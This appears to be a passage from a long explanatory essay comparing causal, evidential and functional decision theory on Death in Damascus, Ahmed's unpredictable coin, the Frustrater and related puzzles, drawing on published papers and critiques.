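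The new description shows that the intuition is unsteady, but it doesn't improve the results of the people who shoot. Those results count against CDT, though, only if we judge an act by what usually happens to people who choose it, and causal decision theorists already refuse to do that in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed, a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases don't refute the theory if Newcomb's problem doesn't, and concludes that they add nothing to the argument against it. Murder Lesion is also a problem for FDT, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* has to defend against it.

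### A safe option that CDT always rejects

Joyce could at least say that CDT permits the safer act. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells took away that defence in 2019 with a case they called the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes so as to frustrate her, as Solomon sets out:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
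|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, but it never has the highest causal expected utility, whatever her credences. The boxes contain $100 between them whatever the prediction was, so their causal expected utilities add up to 100, and at least one must be 50 or more. Deliberation doesn't help, because it drives her credence that she will take the envelope to zero. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, with errors evenly spread, people who take a box average $7.50.

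A causal decision theorist who wants to take the envelope has to explain why this case differs from Newcomb's problem. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the two problems to show how hard it is to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in this one. Borchert (2023) had argued earlier, in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, that the supposed counterexample fails if evidence can be unspecific, so that it does not support any precise credence.

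Solomon replied in January 2025 that the envelope appeals to people because they dislike risk. He uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, which starts with the value of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person might square that probability. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 that the predictor foresaw the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Box A then offers a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, compared with 50 without the adjustment. The envelope is worth 40 with or without the adjustment, so a risk-averse follower of CDT can take it.

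Risk aversion can also reverse CDT's initial advice in the Psychopath Button. Suppose Paul has a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, and the payoffs are −1,000 for pressing if he is one, 100 for pressing if he isn't, and 0 for not pressing. He values pressing at 45 if he is neutral about risk, but at −7.25 if he squares the probability of the better outcome. Risk aversion does not help in the symmetric Damascus problem, where the cities are equally risky. Solomon leaves open whether risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, he says, causal decision theorists can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a mistake.

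His defence makes taking the envelope permissible but not required. If the agent is confident enough that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope, a box is almost certain to contain $50 and is the better choice even for her. If the predictor is 90% reliable and probabilities are squared, her deliberation ends in a three-way tie, with her about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

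This remaining doubt matters in Spencer's sequel, Two Rooms, where the agent can collect $35 in one room or face the Frustrater in the other. A risk-neutral follower of CDT expects that in the Frustrater's room she would take a box and get less than $35, so she chooses the $35, even though she could have had $40 for certain from the envelope. Solomon answers that a risk-averse follower would expect to take the envelope and so would enter the Frustrater's room. But if she expects to take a box 15% of the time, as the tie suggests, that room is worth only about $30 by his own formula. She too would choose the $35, unless she could count on herself to break the tie in favour of the envelope.

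Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes another self-frustrating choice that costs a follower of CDT money. One of two boxes contains $1 million, and a brain scan has already revealed which box the agent will eventually take. She can take either box now, or accept a guaranteed $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. Ahmed argues that CDT makes her decline the $1,000, even though she can foresee that this will leave her $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way. She has to choose between the boxes either way, so a dislike of risk does not obviously explain why she should accept the money.

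## Is it rational to pay for a coin Death cannot predict, and does functional decision theory explain why?

The coin that Death cannot predict comes from Arif Ahmed's paper *Dicing with Death* (2014). A merchant sells it for a small fee, and the man who buys it goes to Aleppo if it lands heads and stays in Damascus if tails. Death foresaw whether the man would buy it. If the man doesn't buy it, Death almost certainly knows where he will be.

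Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the coin. Ahmed counts survival as 10. On the scale used here, let the fee be 1, and let d be the man's credence that the book names Damascus. Then:

- U(stay) = 100(1 − d)
- U(flee) = 100d
- U(coin) = 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49

Under CDT, the expected values of the two cities add up to 100, so the better city is always worth at least 50. The coin is worth 49 whatever the man believes about Death, so CDT always rejects it, like the envelope in the Frustrater case. Yet half of the people who buy the coin survive, and hardly anyone else does. EDT recommends buying it, and if Death never erred, EDT would recommend paying any fee below 50. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

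### Can indecision do the coin's job?

A causal decision theorist can reply that the man already has a coin. If deliberation leaves him evenly divided between the cities, something other than his reasons will have to break the tie, and he may as well let it do so for free. This reply fails if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end. In his answer to Ahmed, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz therefore considers four cases. His average payoffs, converted from a scale on which survival counts 10, are:

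| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can Death foresee how indecision ends? | Undecided follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 49 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 49 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only when Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands, as Ahmed assumes. The 0 for EDT in the second row seems too low. Schwarz arrives at it because EDT permits a firm decision to go to Aleppo, but a follower of EDT is indifferent between the cities and would also survive half the time if he broke the tie on a whim.

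Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in Ahmed's case. Skyrms valued a state of indecision at the average value of the acts, which would be 50 here. But if Death foresees how the indecision will end, an undecided man is sure to die, and his indecision is worth 0. He has no idea which city Death is in, so CDT values going straight to either one at 50, which gives him reason to stop being undecided. No decision is stable either, so CDT has no equilibrium here. Deciding on a city is unstable for the usual reason. Deciding to buy the coin is unstable because Death is then no more likely to be in one city than the other, and the man could save the fee by simply going to Aleppo.

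Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the man must give up both his arms to buy the coin. If he is sure he will buy it, he should also think that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume some option must be rational and can see that neither city is. He also grants that deciding to buy the coin has the highest value of all the unstable states, which comes close to conceding Ahmed's verdict.

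In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz remained unsure what to say when there is no stable state. He thought that perhaps every option is irrational, decision theory gives no answer, or it needs a backup rule. A commenter he calls Dmitri replied that the old equilibrium survives if indecision doesn't count as an option. Schwarz agreed that it isn't an option, but insisted that a theory which can leave people undecided must take into account any loss that indecision causes them.

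Lu doubts that Ahmed's story is coherent. Death has no relevant data if he predicts from the man's past behaviour, because the man has never faced this choice. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation ends in the same tie and cannot reveal how the man will break it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues similarly that in any realistic unstable problem, reasoning by CDT amounts to randomizing in one's head, so the predictor will not be accurate.

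That may be true of realistic predictors, but it doesn't show that the story is incoherent. A man who cannot tell how he will break a tie may still break it by habit, and a Death who simulated his whole brain could predict that choice but not the result of an indeterministic coin toss.

Lu also uses two penalty kicks to defend CDT on the assumption that Death does have this power. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. He should obviously use it, as CDT recommends, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading him. In the second version, the goalkeeper makes his prediction as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget is useless in this version, and that Ahmed's coin is useless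 for the same reason.

It is harder to believe that the goalkeeper would succeed with his eyes closed. But if he does, kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score once in a hundred tries. Someone who wanted to buy the coin will also want to use the gadget, so the comparison does little to resolve the disagreement.

### A ticket that pays only if he survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a related bet to Joyce in conversation. The man now has four buttons, which let him choose either city with or without a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. If Death never errs, the man's credence at the equilibrium that Death is in Damascus is one half. By his causal calculation, the ticket therefore adds 0.5 × $11 − $1 = $4.50 to the value of either city, so he buys it. Once he knows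 which city he has chosen, he is certain that he will die there, so he sells the ticket back for a cent. He could have foreseen this loss of 99 cents.

The trick works only if he chooses the city and the ticket in a single act. If someone offered him the ticket separately, he would refuse it because he knows Death will be wherever he goes. CDT makes him turn down a real chance of survival when he is offered the coin, and bet on a chance he doesn't believe he has when he is offered the ticket. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) mention in *Functional Decision Theory* that someone could use such mistakes to take money from a follower of CDT repeatedly, but they don't work out how.

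### Changing the choice and the prediction together

Yudkowsky and Soares blame the way a follower of CDT imagines the outcomes of his options. He knows that Death predicts perfectly, yet he evaluates fleeing by imagining that he goes to Aleppo while the entry in Death's book stays the same. Death's prediction is therefore wrong in half of the outcomes he imagines.

FDT treats a person's choice as the output of a decision function, a rule that takes beliefs and desires and returns an act. A good predictor has to work out the output of the same function, or one very like it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, so will the other, unless one is faulty. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. On their view, Death's entry depends in this way on what the man's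 function returns, even though Death wrote it weeks ago.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares and Benjamin Levinstein drafted in 2017 and published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, turns this into a formula. In the notation used here, with f for the man's decision function:

F(A) = sum over K of P(K given do(f = A)) × u(A, K)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting a variable to a chosen value, changing whatever depends on that variable, and leaving everything else alone. CDT applies it to the act. The book does not depend on the act, so the entry stays fixed. FDT applies it to the output of the function, so the act and the entry change together.

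In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Damascus case, Death is infallible, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000, which is 0.1 on the present scale. The man ends up with −0.1 if the function returns "flee", because Death is then in Aleppo, and with 0 if it returns "stay", because Death is then in Damascus. FDT therefore recommends staying, since he will die either way but can save the $1,000 and spend his last night at home. Under CDT, deliberation settles at a credence of 50.05% in staying, so someone who acts on those odds pays to flee almost half the time and dies anyway. When fleeing is free, FDT and EDT both rank the two cities equally.

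Ahmed's coin is an easy case for FDT, which recommends buying it. If the function returns "buy the coin", Death foresees the purchase but not the toss, and the man's expected payoff is 49. If it returns either city, Death is there and he gets 0. Even if Death is right only 90% of the time, choosing a city has an expected payoff of just 10. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, the follower of CDT declines the coin.

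EDT also recommends staying and buying the coin, so these cases alone don't favour FDT over EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail case to distinguish the two theories. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and you will respond by paying her $1,000, or there are termites and you won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision function's output affects whether you get a letter but not whether you have termites. CDT also recommends refusing.

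This distinction makes FDT's advice depend on how Death predicts. Suppose he relies on an outward trait that correlates with fleeing. His entry would then not depend on the man's decision function, so FDT would give the same figures as CDT and reject the coin, even if Death were still right nine times in ten. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises this doubt about predictors who sort people into categories, but suggests that FDT might still apply because the people whose past choices established the categories also had decision functions. Gibbard and Harper never explain how Death predicts, and the coin looks attractive anyway. FDT therefore explains the coin's appeal only if one adds an assumption about how he does it.

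### Death on Olympus and Egan's cases

Levinstein and Soares wanted a case that no standard version of CDT could escape by appealing to equilibrium. In Death on Olympus, the man can also climb Mount Olympus, which costs slightly more than survival is worth. If he dies there, he gets to talk to the gods, which he values at one and a half times as much as survival. Converted from their scale, on which survival counts 1,000, the payoffs are:

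| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay in Damascus | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climb Olympus | −0.1 | −0.1 | 50 |

Wherever Death is, the other city is better than climbing Olympus, and CDT rules out climbing at every credence. Since Death always predicts correctly, someone who chooses a city gets 0 and someone who climbs gets 50. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing.

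CDT has to reject the mountain in this example, but the example is less persuasive than the coin. Like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, going to the mountain is worse than an alternative whatever the predictor has done, yet goes with a better result. Someone who takes both boxes therefore already has a reason to stay off the mountain.

Levinstein and Soares also apply FDT to Egan's cases. They assume that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. Whether Paul is a psychopath then depends on what his decision function returns, so under FDT he should not press the button. Under CDT, he ends up at an equilibrium where he may still press it with a small probability.

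Murder Lesion is harder to explain with FDT, because a lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function. To explain why people with the lesion shoot more often, "Cheating Death in Damascus" supposes that some people are wired to shoot or to refrain automatically, and that the lesion affects which wiring a person has. FDT determines the act only in people without such wiring. One in five of them has the lesion, so shooting has an expected utility of 2 for them, as in Joyce's calculation before deliberation, and FDT recommends it.

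*Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. But earlier the paper calls it irrational that followers of CDT do predictably worse than people who never shoot. If FDT is not to blame for the automatic shooters, CDT isn't either.

### Do followers of FDT do better?

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz published his objections from refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He calls some of FDT's recommendations insane. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people whose function returns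 "refuse" rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

A defender of FDT commented in 2022 that it would recommend paying if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer fallible. Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of a similar case shows how fallible she must be. Paying costs you the demand, while refusing has an expected cost equal to the damage multiplied by the chance that she wrongly expects you to pay. If the damage is $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, FDT recommends refusing only if that chance is below one in a million. The commenter is right about most blackmailers, but Schwarz's argument needs only one who is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and the commenter gave no reason to rule her out.

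Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. Schwarz objects that this claim assumes their account of dependence. On an evidential account, EDT often does better than FDT. On a causal account, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. A causal decision theorist could say the same about Ahmed's coin, because the agent's survival also depends on where Death is waiting.

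Schwarz does accept that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might care how other people treat agents of that kind. But he would rather build an agent that follows CDT, cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two camps are answering different questions, and quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for. That would explain why neither side is impressed by the other's examples, but it doesn't settle whether the man in Damascus should pay the merchant.

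### Which functions change together?

To apply FDT, an agent must work out what would happen if a function returned something other than its actual output. But a function's output is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false assumption. One could infer that Death would be in Aleppo if the function returned "flee", and equally that he would be in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

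In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek offers a partial solution, although he favours CDT. Most people don't know which function they use. If "the man's decision function" means whichever one he has, it is possible for his function to recommend fleeing, because he might have had a different one. On this reading, FDT still tells him to stay in Damascus. Only an agent certain of its own algorithm, as a program that can read its source code might be, has to reason about impossibilities. Kocurek argues that even this reasoning need not break the rules of probability, though he doesn't claim to have a complete theory of it.

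Another problem for FDT is deciding when two functions are similar enough to change together. William MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours does not. Is it running the same algorithm as ours? The recent essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that no fact settles such questions, and concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of you.

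One reader replied that the calculators count as the same for this purpose, because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other will. You can likewise assume that your own function returns "flee" and infer what you can about Death. This works well when you can prove that the two programs match. When the match is loose, it is hard to see how the inference differs from the ordinary evidence that EDT uses, some of which FDT was meant to ignore. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* who takes FDT seriously thinks that, without a theory of similarity, FDT applies only to exact copies.

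Another reader of the essay replied that causal diagrams also lack firm foundations, since Pearl's definition of an intervention is somewhat circular. The objection is fair as philosophy, but researchers can at least test causal claims by experiment. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the predictor's success as such a causal question. Its diagram of Newcomb's problem includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the theory a person follows might show in eye movements, body language or brain activity that the predictor can observe. How the decision theories compare depends on how strongly the agent's theory affects the prediction. In the Damascus case, the question is whether changing the man's way of making decisions before Death wrote the entry would have led Death to write a different city.
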